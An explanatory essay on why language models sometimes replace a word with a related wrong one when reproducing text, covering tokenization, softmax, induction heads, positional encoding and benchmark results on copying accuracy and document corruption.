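# Why language models substitute a related but wrong word when they reproduce earlier text

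## The slip and the two explanations for it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one word at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. People often use these programs to copy text, for example by asking a chatbot to return a paragraph with one sentence changed or to repeat an earlier answer. When copying, the model may replace a single word with a different one that is related in meaning, form or usage, an error we can call near-miss substitution.

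Here is a sentence from an imaginary style guide, followed by a copy that was also made up, not produced by a real model.

> Put the title of a short poem in quotation marks and the title of a book in italics.

> Put the title of a short poem in question marks and the title of a book in italics.

"Quotation" is the source word, the one in the text to be copied, and "question" is the rival word. Both words start with "qu" and end with "tion", which make up six of the eight letters in "question". The phrases "quotation marks" and "question marks" both name punctuation, and they appear in the same places, such as grammar books and style guides, often after words like "in", "with" or "add".

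Without "marks", though, "quotation" and "question" lose most of their resemblance in meaning, since a quotation is a piece of somebody's wording and a question is a request for an answer. An explanation based on meaning therefore has to apply to the whole phrase.

Psychologists who study speech errors would call this a mixed error, because the wrong word resembles the right one in both meaning and form. Almost any explanation of miscopying would predict such an error, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Researchers also still have much to learn about which wrong words models produce. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), which measures how performance declines as a model's task gets heavier, lists that question among its next steps, along with how copying works and when it fails.

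### Copying by prediction

A language model reproduces a sentence by predicting it again, one piece at a time, with the earlier text as part of its input. A word processor duplicates the stored characters, so it cannot replace one word with another while copying. A language model cannot copy this way unless its developers give it a separate tool.

The pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, or punctuation. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number, and the model receives only the numbers. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the string "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens, "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with the space before a word included in its token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use because they can inspect its internals, treats spaces the same way. Its tokenizer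 therefore encodes a word differently at the very start of a text, where no space comes before it, according to the documentation of MindFormers, a software library.

GPT-2's tokenizer treats " quotation", with its leading space, as a single token, according to Neuronpedia, a public website about the insides of language models. " question" is almost certainly a single token too, because the procedure that builds such a vocabulary merges the most frequent strings first, and "question" is much more common than "quotation". This is an inference, but anyone with the tokenizer can check it.

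Both words contain "qu" and "tion", but GPT-2 receives each word as a single token with its own number, and the numbers don't show that the words share letters. If the similar spelling contributes to the slip, the model must have learned about it indirectly during training, for instance from texts that spell words out, hyphenate them or misspell them.

Other tokenizers could divide the words differently. The tokenizer file for Google's Gemma 4, in the copy that Ollama hosts, has entries for " qu", "ot", "ation", "est" and "ion". A tokenizer with only short pieces like these could split the source word, "quotation", into " qu", "ot", "ation" and the wrong word, "question", into " qu", "est", "ion". The first token would then be the same for both words, and the slip would happen at the second. (Gemma 4's own vocabulary has more than 258,000 entries, so it probably includes both words whole.)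 Anyone studying a slip of this kind needs to know how the tokenizer splits the two words, because that determines the token at which they first differ.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The model turns each token in the window into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers. Components of these layers, called attention heads, retrieve information from earlier positions. At the current position, a head computes a query, which is a kind of search request, and compares it with a label, called a key, at every earlier position. It then blends the contents of those positions, called values, giving more weight to positions whose keys best match the query.

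Keys and values for earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software caches them instead of computing them again for every new token. By the time the model reaches "in" on its second pass through the style-guide sentence, the word "quotation" is stored as a token number in the context and as cached numbers in every layer. The heads use the cached numbers, not the letters.

### From scores to a word

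At the end of all this the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) writes out the calculation for GPT-2. Call the output of the last layer x. The model normalises x (it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation), multiplies the result by a learned scale γ, and adds a learned constant β. It then takes the inner product with a vector e that belongs to the token in question:

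logit = e · (γ × (x − mean) / standard deviation) + e · β

The first term depends on the context because x does, while the second is a fixed number for each token, the same at every position in every text. *Measuring Affinity* reports that tokens with a more negative fixed number tend to have lower probabilities. The second term therefore makes some words slightly less likely whatever the text is about. Of the two words here, "question" probably has the higher fixed number because it is more common, but this is a guess.

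A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718, unrelated to the vector above) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes, the values add up to 1 across the vocabulary. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so "question" always has some chance unless the software removes unlikely candidates afterwards. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "question" is the strongest rival and the logit of "quotation" is 5 higher, "quotation" is about 148 times as likely. If its logit is only 1 higher, it is about 2.7 times as likely. The source margin is the logit of the source token minus that of its strongest rival, so the rival is more likely when the margin is below zero.

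The program picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the input. If that token was "question", the model then predicts what follows "question", and "marks" fits well.

### Text the model wrote and text it received

A standard model of this type is no better at repeating its own words than somebody else's, as long as the tokens and everything before them are the same. The values at each position depend on the tokens up to that position, their order, and the model's fixed weights, not on who wrote the tokens.

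Two experiments with GPT-2 in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) happen to show both situations. In one, GPT-2 generated text step by step: the program computed the logits from the cache, drew a token, and recorded that token's log-probability. In the other, GPT-2 generated nothing, and the program scored a finished text in a single pass. The quantity is the same in both, namely the probability of each token given a start marker and all the tokens before it. The paper did not set out to compare written with supplied text, and it had no need to, since the equivalence follows from how the model works. (Computers may round the two calculations slightly differently, which could matter if two candidates were almost tied.)

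"The same tokens in the same context" requires more than the same wording. GPT-2 adds information about each token's absolute position, so a sentence has different internal values at the top of a document and on page three. Chat systems also insert tokens that mark whose turn it is. Pasting an old answer into a new message therefore changes the context, even if the answer is word-for-word the same.

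The tokens may also change if an application saves a model's output as ordinary text and later feeds it back in, because the tokenizer has to split the text again and may split it in different places. *Look It Up* (2026), which is about hiding watermarks in generated text, cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki for the model Llama 2 7B. Typically fewer than 0.3% of tokens were affected, but 33.6% of texts 200 tokens long contained at least one affected token.

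That probably does little harm to copying. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models words in unusual splits and asked them to repeat each word, correcting any typos. The base model (before training to follow instructions) recognised the words about as well as the instruction-trained version. But neither did better than chance when shown a correctly spelled word in an unusual split next to a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled. So the models could recover the word, but apparently not its exact spelling.

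This assumes that the earlier text is still in the context window, where attention heads can access its cached values. Long conversations may exceed the window, and some systems then replace older passages with a summary or compress the cached values. If the summary mentions only "punctuation around titles", the model can no longer copy the word "quotation" and has to reconstruct it.

A model may also reproduce a text that was never in the conversation, such as a famous poem, which it learned in training and stores across its weights. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely models are to produce such texts exactly or almost exactly. For one passage, the exact wording had a probability below one in a thousand, while all versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of about 41%. For another,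 the measured probability was zero for the exact version and 64% for versions within two edits. That gap came from a difference in hyphenation, which is a much smaller error than a wrong word, but the figures still show that a model can be quite likely to produce a text almost exactly even when it is very unlikely to produce it word for word.

### The token-level and meaning-level accounts

In the simplest case, the style-guide sentence is intact in the context. The model has just produced "Put the title of a short poem in" for the second time and must now predict the next word.

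On the token-level account, the slip comes from competition among tokens, driven by matching context, frequency and form. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find the earlier stretch that matches the current one and raise the score of the token that followed it, " quotation". Meanwhile, the rest of the network raises the scores of tokens that often appear in such surroundings, including " question". If the match is weak, or the heads spread their attention over several places, the source margin shrinks and the more common word may score higher. This account doesn't require the model to represent what a quotation mark is.

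The meaning-level account adds a step. The language model first retrieves a representation of what the phrase means, something like "the punctuation that goes around a title", and then finds words for it. The slip happens because the representation is blurred or because the wrong words get attached to an accurate one. *Back to the Future* (2025) gives a precise account of the first case for human speakers. Its statistical model of word substitutions represents the intended word as a vector of numbers, adds random noise to it, and treats every word in the vocabulary as a candidate. The statistical model also includes each candidate's frequency and its predictability in context. So a preference for common words would fit the meaning-level account as easily as it fits the competing one.

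This account does not easily explain the example, however, because the words closest in meaning to "quotation" are probably words about quoting. Neuronpedia has a page for one direction in GPT-2's early layers that an automatic labeller named "quotation marks". The tokens that direction promotes most include " quote", " quotes", " quotation", " phrases", " wording" and " excerpts", and " Question" is not in the top ten. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one direction in one small model, and a second automatic label on the same page mentions only the word "quote". To arrive at "question", the model would have to be working with the whole phrase, as a kind of punctuation mark, and even then "brackets" or "exclamation marks" would be reasonable candidates. The shared "qu" could help to explain why the model picks "question" over them, in which case form would also play a part.

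The token-level account also has a weakness. It relies on the two phrases occurring in similar contexts, but according to the distributional hypothesis, which has a long history in linguistics, you can learn much of what a word means from the contexts in which it occurs. If usage counts as meaning, the two accounts begin to merge. Distinguishing them requires a more specific version of the meaning-level account, in which the model has an internal representation of the sense that would be much the same for a synonym or a translation, and this representation helps produce the copy. Researchers can test this version by intervening on the model's internal values.

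Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers build and train language models on next-token prediction, but objects to describing the models as "just" next-token predictors. That description may make it seem that there is nothing to test, because the wrong word would simply be a mistake about tokens. In discussing this view, Grzankowski quotes Murray Shanahan's remark that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction with a sufficiently performant model".

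*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) stresses that the phrase also covers two activities. In training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct earlier tokens. In use, it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. Both descriptions cover only what goes in and what comes out. A program that matches strings of tokens and one that works out a meaning and then looks for a word could produce the same list of probabilities, with "question" at the top. Calling them both next-token predictors therefore doesn't explain how they get from input to output.

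A representation of meaning might well help a model produce correct tokens, for example in translation, where the words to produce are not in the source text. Training could therefore favour such a representation even though it rewards only correct tokens. A defender of the token-level account could still object that there is no need to assume meanings as well, which is a fair warning against reading too much into fluent output. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that some attention heads copy individual tokens while others carry whole words, and that the two kinds work in parallel in the same models. If this is right, these models contain the mechanisms that both accounts propose, and a slip could start in either one or in both at once.

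## How often models miscopy text, and what kinds of error they make

A model can miscopy text in several ways, most of which don't involve substituting a related word. It may lose its place and skip a paragraph, return to one it has already copied, or repeat a single line hundreds of times. It may continue copying past the end of the requested passage. It may get one word wrong in an otherwise correct passage. If the user asked for a copy with certain changes, the model may also change a word that it should have left alone.

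How to classify a near-miss substitution depends on the task. If the user asked the model to repeat the style-guide sentence, "question marks" is a wrong word inside the passage. If the user asked it to change "short poem" to "song" and keep everything else, "question marks" is an unrequested change. The difference may matter because a model that has to change some parts of the source may also change parts it was told to keep.

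Losing the place and running past the end reveal little about word choice, since every word may be correct but in the wrong position. Most tests of copying, however, combine all these errors into one score.

### Exact copies of a passage

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, gave models a source text and asked them to return part of it exactly. They used four kinds of text:

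- Contracts, from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model had to find clauses by their headings and return them in JSON, a format for structured data.
- Scientific articles. The model had to return a passage about, say, a laboratory procedure, given the section title and the opening words.
- Python code. The model had to explain briefly what a block of code was for and then quote it.
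- Random strings of letters, digits and symbols, laid out like the private key files that people use to log in to servers.

The measure was exact match, the share of answers identical to the target. One wrong character made the whole answer a failure, except for differences in blank lines and some spacing. This standard is harsh for long passages. If a model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each token wrong, it would copy 500 tokens without error only about 61% of the time (0.999^500).

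The table shows exact match in per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). It also includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest average of the three commercial models in the study.

| Source text | Test cases | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 141 | 16 | 96 | 56 |
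| Scientific articles | 145 | 77 | 94 | 77 |
| Python code | 229 | 80 | 98 | 97 |
| Random strings | 250 | 67 | 90 | 99 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the errors were mainly of two kinds. In an internal mismatch, the model replaced the correct token with a plausible wrong one partway through the passage. Substituting a related but wrong word would be an error of this kind. In a boundary overrun, the model kept copying after the passage should have ended. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many errors of each kind they found.

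They describe two failures that they picked at random. In one, the model was copying a random, meaningless string and wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv", at a point where the source margin had dipped just below zero. This error, a lower-case letter in place of a capital, is the only wrong token they show in detail. In the other failure, the model stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, which is neither a mismatch nor an overrun.

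### Why the contract scores are so low

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 248 of the 250 random strings perfectly but got only 79 of the 141 contract answers right. This would be surprising if copying were the difficulty, because a random string gives the model nothing to go on except the string itself. Many words in a contract have plausible substitutes, which could cause errors that random strings can't, but the effect of fine-tuning suggests a more ordinary explanation.

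After one training pass through 658 contract examples, Qwen3-8B improved from 23 to 136 correct answers out of 141. It could presumably copy English words before the training, but a few hundred examples can teach it what the expected answer looks like, such as where a clause ends, whether the clause includes its heading, and how to write line breaks inside JSON.

Some of the targets would be hard to guess without such examples. In the contract example that Zhang and colleagues print, the target has "201380721_5" in the middle of a sentence. This looks like a document number from the foot of a page, and a person copying the clause might well leave it out. In their example from a scientific article, the target lacks a citation number that is in the source, so a perfect copy would apparently count as wrong.

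The wording of the instruction also mattered. One rephrasing cut Qwen3-8B's exact match on scientific articles from 77% to 56%, while another gave 78%. The passages were the same each time, so the drop probably occurred because the rephrasing changed which stretch of text the model returned, not because the words were harder to copy.

The researchers also restricted the decoder, the part of the software that picks each token, to continuations consistent with the source. If wrong words had caused many of the failures, this restriction should have fixed them. Averaged over three small models, exact match on scientific articles rose only from 62.3% to 62.5%. On code it rose from 77% to 89%, so wrong tokens may have played a larger part there. On contracts it fell to zero, because the clauses had to go inside JSON, which the source doesn't contain.

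This suggests that most of Qwen3-8B's 118 contract failures, perhaps more than a hundred, were errors in formatting or in choosing the passage. But the researchers did not sort the failures by cause, and fine-tuning may also have made the copying itself more reliable.

The random strings, where the model has hardly anything to select, give mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning taught much beyond the form of the answer. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning raised exact match on contracts from 6% to 90% but on random strings only from 54% to 56%, which is consistent with it teaching little else. But Qwen3-8B improved on random strings too, from 67% to 90%. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B got five of the 141 contract answers wrong, so at most five contained a wrong word.

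### Words changed by mistake

To study wrong words, it helps to separate them from errors where the model loses its place in the text. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, a preprint by the independent researcher Hennadii Kutomanov, separates the two.

Kutomanov gave models a text made of random, unrelated words and a list of rules for replacing certain words with others. The models had to reproduce the whole text with the rules applied. For example, if one rule was to replace "river" with "candle", the model should change every "river" to "candle" and leave every word that no rule covers (a background word) as it is. The replacement words never occur in the original text, so if "candle" appears in place of a background word, the model has used a replacement word where it didn't belong, which Kutomanov calls a misfire.

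To detect misfires, a program has to work out which word of the answer corresponds to which word of the source. Comparing the tenth line with the tenth line stops working as soon as the model skips one. Kutomanov's program therefore aligns the texts in two stages:

1. It finds lines that are identical once it has undone the replacements, and uses them as anchors. Between two anchors, it pairs up the remaining lines if more than half of the words in the shorter one agree.
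2. Within each pair of lines, it compares the words by position if the lines are equally long. Otherwise, it chooses the pairing that needs the fewest insertions, omissions and substitutions.

A source word with no counterpart in the answer counts as an omission, and an extra word in the answer counts as an insertion. Both mean that the model has lost its place in the source text. A wrong word that replaces a source word counts separately, as a word error.

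Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed data from Kutomanov's study and found that the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, often changed background words. In 95% of these cases, a rule supplied the new word. This figure covers only that model, and only the 38% of its answers in which every line had the right number of words. Kutomanov confirmed the result, but Sarkar pointed out that this selection favours the less damaged answers.

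Most of these wrong words were already in the prompt. In two thirds of the answers where the model changed background words, it still made every requested replacement correctly, so it had not simply misunderstood the task. If models also substitute words from the prompt in ordinary copying, anyone investigating our slip should check whether "question marks" appears elsewhere in the conversation.

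The experiment may exaggerate this effect, though, because the model's task included writing the replacement words. In all seven models that Kutomanov tested, misfires became more frequent as the rules applied to a larger share of the text. A text of random words also has no topic that could make a rival word more likely, as a passage about punctuation might do for "question".

When Kutomanov aligned all of GPT-4o mini's answers from the previous study, misfires made up 0.66% of 4.9 million background words, or about 33,000. The model made far more errors by losing its place in the text. Of the 8.2 million positions in the alignment, 2.7 million had no match. The end of the text was missing from 423 of the 2,958 answers, and in 77 the model repeated one line or word hundreds of times. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the tasks included loads heavy enough to make the answers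 collapse.

Models also lose their place in more ordinary work, especially in long texts. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-4o translated programs from one language to another. GPT-4o left out substantial fragments in 1.67% of cases when the excerpt had fewer than 200 lines, and in 47.4% when the excerpt had about 700.

Models also make unrequested changes outside artificial texts. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which Kutomanov also cites, GPT-5.5 repaired 82.3% of faulty programs correctly but made more than four times as many unnecessary edits as Opus 4.7. Adding an instruction to preserve the original code reduced average excess editing by about a third. Many of the unnecessary edits may have been attempts to improve the code, which is different from writing "question" for "quotation" by mistake.

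### Damage over many edits

People often ask a model to make a series of edits to the same document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated this with DELEGATE-52, a test with 310 work environments from 52 professional domains. Each environment has real documents and several editing tasks.

Every task is paired with one that undoes it. For example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in order of date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original document, so the researchers can measure errors by comparing the two instead of writing a correct answer for every task. They ran ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits) and started a new session for each edit.

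The three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost 3% to 6% of the document content after the first round trip and an average of 25% by the end. Losses were greater in longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000.

Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the loss came from rare, severe failures, which they define as round trips that lose at least 10 points. For the three best models, the share was between 81% and 86%. The remainder includes any near-miss substitutions that each did little damage, along with every other small error.

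A small change in wording can lower the score a lot, and some wrong words may not affect it at all. For each domain, a program converts the document into structured data and compares the parts that matter. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead doesn't change it.

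The models in the main experiment wrote out the edited files in full, so they had to copy even the parts that should stay the same. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with a basic set of tools, and all four did worse, even though tools that edit files directly could avoid this copying. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. It still wrote files out in full in about half of the cases, and using tools about doubled the text it had to read. More refined tools might do better.

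### Repeating an earlier reply

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) test comes closest to a user asking a chatbot to repeat an earlier answer. As *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes it, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a riddle about cars, and gets a different response each time. At the end, the user asks the model to repeat one of them, such as the sixth riddle about cars, with a random code in front of it. A reply without the code scores zero. Otherwise, SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool, scores the reply's similarity to the original from 0 to 1.

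Testers call the identical requests "needles". According to EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*, a conversation contains two, four or eight needles and is between 4,000 and a million tokens long.

Scores have risen quickly. In September 2025, Mai and Attia's best result was 0.256, from the model Palmyra X5. A few wrong words can't produce a score that low, so the model must often have returned the wrong text or left out the code.

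By 2026, LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.930, but the average over eight models was only 0.389. The models' developers reported all of these figures themselves. The programmer Simon Willison gives results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on OpenAI's "eight-needle benchmark", which is presumably the same test. The model scored 100% in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% in those of 512,000 to a million. Several versions of MRCR exist, so these scores may not be fully comparable.

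Even a very high score says little about single words. SequenceMatcher counts the characters in the stretches that match, doubles that number, and divides it by the total number of characters in both texts. Take an original of 500 words, or about 3,000 characters with spaces, and a copy that is perfect except for one "question" in place of "quotation". The two words share "qu" and "tion", so only "ota" in the original and "es" in the copy fail to match. That leaves 2,997 matching characters, and the copy is one character shorter than the original:

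score = 2 × 2,997 / (3,000 + 2,999) = 0.9992

The slip lowers the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a nine-letter replacement with no matching letters would lower it by only 0.3 points. In a 50-word riddle, the "question" error would lower it by about 0.8 points, which is still easy to overlook in an average.

A result of 100% can therefore include some slips. If it was rounded to one decimal place, the true average could be as low as 99.95%. At that average, as many as six in ten replies of 500 words could contain "question" for "quotation" if everything else was correct, though so many would be unlikely.

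### The missing count

None of these tests measures how often models replace a word with a related one. Kutomanov's alignment comes closest because it isolates the wrong words, but the published count covers only those that came from a rule.

If rules supplied 95% of the changed background words in all of GPT-4o mini's answers, as they did in the less damaged ones, then with misfires at 0.66%, about 0.035% of background words, or one in 2,900, changed into something else. These would include misspellings, wrong endings and words from neighbouring lines, so related words would be rarer still. This rough estimate is for one small model under heavy load, and ordinary prose may well produce more near-misses than random words do.

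Researchers could count these substitutions properly by applying the same kind of alignment to ordinary prose. They would keep only the places where the model stayed in position but wrote a different word, then judge whether the two words are related in meaning, form or usage. They would also need to know how often two words from the same text are related by chance, since any two words from a style guide may have something in common. The test would need a lot of copied text. If models made one near-miss substitution in 10,000 words, 500-word passages would yield, on average, one example in every 20 passages.

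## How a model finds the next word to copy

A language model has to find its place in the earlier text again before it copies each token. It keeps no separate pointer to the last word it copied, so its attention heads have to recover the place from the text itself and whatever positional information is available to them. Researchers understand the method that induction heads use especially well.

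### Token induction, step by step

Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in 2021 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the internals of language models. They found it in very small models with two layers of attention heads and little else. The mechanism needs one head in each layer. Suppose the text contains "in quotation marks" and the model has just written "in" for the second time.

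1. When the model first read " quotation", a head in the first layer attended to the token before it, " in", and added a record of that token to the numbers stored at " quotation". This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second " in", a head in the second layer computes a query that amounts to "a position that comes right after ' in'". This is the induction head.
3. The key at " quotation" fits the query, thanks to the record from step 1, so the induction head gives that position most of its attention.
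4. The head carries the value from that position to the current one, and its output raises the logit of " quotation".

Each key describes the token before it, so a search for " in" finds the token that followed " in" earlier, which is the one to copy. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) writes the pattern as "A B C … A", which the head completes with B. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and adds nothing.

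To test this explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and copying means it raises the score of the token it attends to. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) explains that separate weights control the two. The query and key weights determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights determine what it adds to the scores. A head can therefore attend to the right stretch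 of text without copying the next word. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also measures "anti-induction", in which a head finds the earlier occurrence but helps to predict the token before it.

Larger models have induction heads too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) looked for them in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, by giving the model repeated sequences of random tokens. Two heads in the middle layers were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to the next-token prediction.

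GPT-2 seems to have a second way to find the next word to copy. According to Olsson and colleagues, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions, so the induction head can attend to the position after each one. They call this pointer arithmetic, and it relies on the absolute positions that GPT-2 stores with each token.

### How much context a head can match

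Matching a single token would be a poor way to copy English because the same token can precede different words. Even in the one-sentence style guide, " in" comes before both "quotation marks" and "italics".

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that some induction heads match a run of several tokens, and that these heads are important when a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. The *Primer* also describes "fuzzy" versions of both steps, in which a head matches a context related in meaning to the current one, or raises the score of a token related to the one it attends to. Such a head could treat "poem in" as a match for "sonnet in". The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues describe also go beyond the simplest token-level account, since they attend to the last token of a word instead of the token about to be copied.

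When the current token has several earlier occurrences, the heads have to favour one. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested how well they do this in novels by copying whatever followed the chosen occurrence. It compared the choices of 16 attention heads with those of four rules that used only the text, such as taking the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The rules gave 53% to 60% of the heads' improvement in prediction. So the heads' choice depends on more than the longest matching run, though this comparison doesn't show what else it depends on.

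### Two phrases after similar words

Suppose the style guide had a second sentence, also invented:

> Put the title of a short poem in quotation marks and the title of a book in italics. Put the title of a doubtful poem in question marks until an editor has confirmed it.

A model is copying this passage and has just written "Put the title of a short poem in". A head that matches only " in" finds three candidates, " quotation", " italics" and " question". A head that matches " poem in" finds two, " quotation" and " question". Only a head that matches " short poem in" can single out the right one. The earlier words, "Put the title of a", don't help because they are the same in both sentences.

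The table uses invented numbers to show how this could change the outcome. In this example, full attention to a token adds 10 to its logit, 60% of the attention adds 6, and so on. The rest of the network also raises the logit of "question" by 2 relative to the other two words because "question" is more common.

| Match | Attention to "quotation" | Attention to "question" | Attention to "italics" | Source margin |
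|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 5% | 5% | 6.5 |
| Partial | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Tied | 48% | 48% | 4% | −2.0 |

In the first row, "quotation" is about 665 times as likely as "question". In the second, the attention still favours the right word by a wide margin, but "quotation" is only about 1.6 times as likely, so a program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would often write "question". In the third, the lookup favours neither word, so the head start makes "question" about seven times as likely as "quotation". Real models have many heads, whose effects don't simply add up like this, but a lookup divided between two places should still give the rest of the network more influence over the choice.

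Once the model has written "question marks", its latest text matches the second sentence better than the first. A head that matches two tokens will now promote " until", and the copy may continue with "until an editor has confirmed it". Jumping to the wrong sentence like this is a much larger error than substituting a related word. To get only one word wrong, the model has to return to the first sentence and write "and the title of a book". Some heads might bring it back, for example by matching a longer stretch or by keeping track of position. But if confusion between similar passages were a common cause of wrong words, we would expect to find quite a few of these jumps alongside the single-word errors.

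### Matching the text or tracking the position

A person copying a list could avoid the confusion by counting, writing the 14th item after the 13th whatever the items are. Language models might be able to do something similar. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two methods of copying. The position-based method works out the number of the next token and fetches the token with that number. The context-based method matches the last few tokens, as induction heads do, and fails when those tokens occur in several places.

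In June 2026, researchers tested which method models use by having GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copy highly repetitive texts. Gemini's reasoning was set to low, and DeepSeek's and Qwen's was switched off.

In the binary-copy task, the model had to repeat a string that used only two symbols and was 128 to 4,095 symbols long. Some strings were 95% "a" and 5% "b". Others had a nested structure. To build these, the researchers started with one symbol, then repeatedly replaced the string with two copies of itself separated by a random symbol, so long stretches recurred. They chose symbols that were each a single token for the model being tested, so awkward tokenization can't explain the errors.

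The list-conversion task is closer to ordinary work. The model received 200 to 500 measurements from a made-up physics experiment, such as a swinging pendulum, and had to rewrite them as a Python list. The measurements repeated in a cycle of 2 to 10 numbers to the end.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy was often well below 50% on the longer ones. Wen and colleagues take the lower accuracy on longer strings as a sign that the models learned a rule that works only for some lengths. But they scored by exact match, and exact-match accuracy falls with length even if each symbol is equally easy to copy.

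Their test of repetition is more informative because it holds the length at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols and changed each symbol with a fixed probability. With a block of four and a 2% chance of change, about 92% of the blocks stay unchanged (0.98^4). With a 20% chance, about 41% do. All three models in this test, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, copied less accurately when more blocks were unchanged.

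The context-based method would predict this, but there's another possible reason. When a string is very regular with an occasional exception, a model may continue the pattern and miss the exception, even if it has found the right place. The accuracy scores can't separate these two causes.

#### Why training might favour matching

Positional encoding, the way a model represents where tokens are, may explain why models find the next word to copy by matching the last few words. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes it easy for an attention head to attend a fixed distance back, say 12 tokens. In copying, however, the right distance depends on the length of the source. Each token's original is roughly 500 tokens back for a 500-token passage and 600 back for a 600-token passage, plus any instructions in between. A head that attends a fixed distance back can't handle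 both, so the model would first have to work out how long the source is. Matching the last few words works at any length and is easier to learn.

Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with RoPE, or any other encoding based only on relative distance, can't copy every binary string of up to five symbols. They also prove that two layers are enough for much longer strings. Larger models could therefore represent a position-based method, but training doesn't lead them to a reliable one. The researchers say there is still no full theoretical explanation of why this happens.

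The researchers looked inside a small RoPE model that they had trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. Some attention in the first layer went to the markers around the source string, which is consistent with the model working out positions, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. When the model copied one string wrongly, the final head attended to the correct symbols but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. The model seems to have combined the two methods. The commercial models may do the same, but this is conjecture because the researchers could see only their outputs.

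Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, like a cell in a table, and starts a new row at every line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, each token's original is in the same column of the row above (or a fixed number of columns away), however long the text is. The researchers trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters, using either ordinary RoPE or 2D-RoPE, then fine-tuned them to copy unevenly mixed binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. Both copied nearly all strings of that length. At 2,000 symbols, exact match was 27% with ordinary RoPE and 100% with 2D-RoPE. At 4,000, it was 0% with ordinary RoPE and 92% with 2D-RoPE. The advantage is less certain on the nested strings, because two tables in the paper give conflicting scores for what appears to be the same 2D-RoPE model (100% and 66% at the shortest length).

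These results support the idea that positional encoding affects copying. They don't show that 2D-RoPE would prevent "question marks" in a copied paragraph, because binary strings contain no related words that a model could substitute.

### Losing count in a long repeat

A string of one repeated letter is the extreme case. The last few letters match almost every place in the source equally well, but copying from the wrong place does no harm because the next letter is the same everywhere. The model only has difficulty at the end, when it has to stop.

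Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked versions of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. They often failed on strings with long runs of the same letter. Some answers went on far too long and others stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing 112 times on the repetitive strings and never on the random ones.

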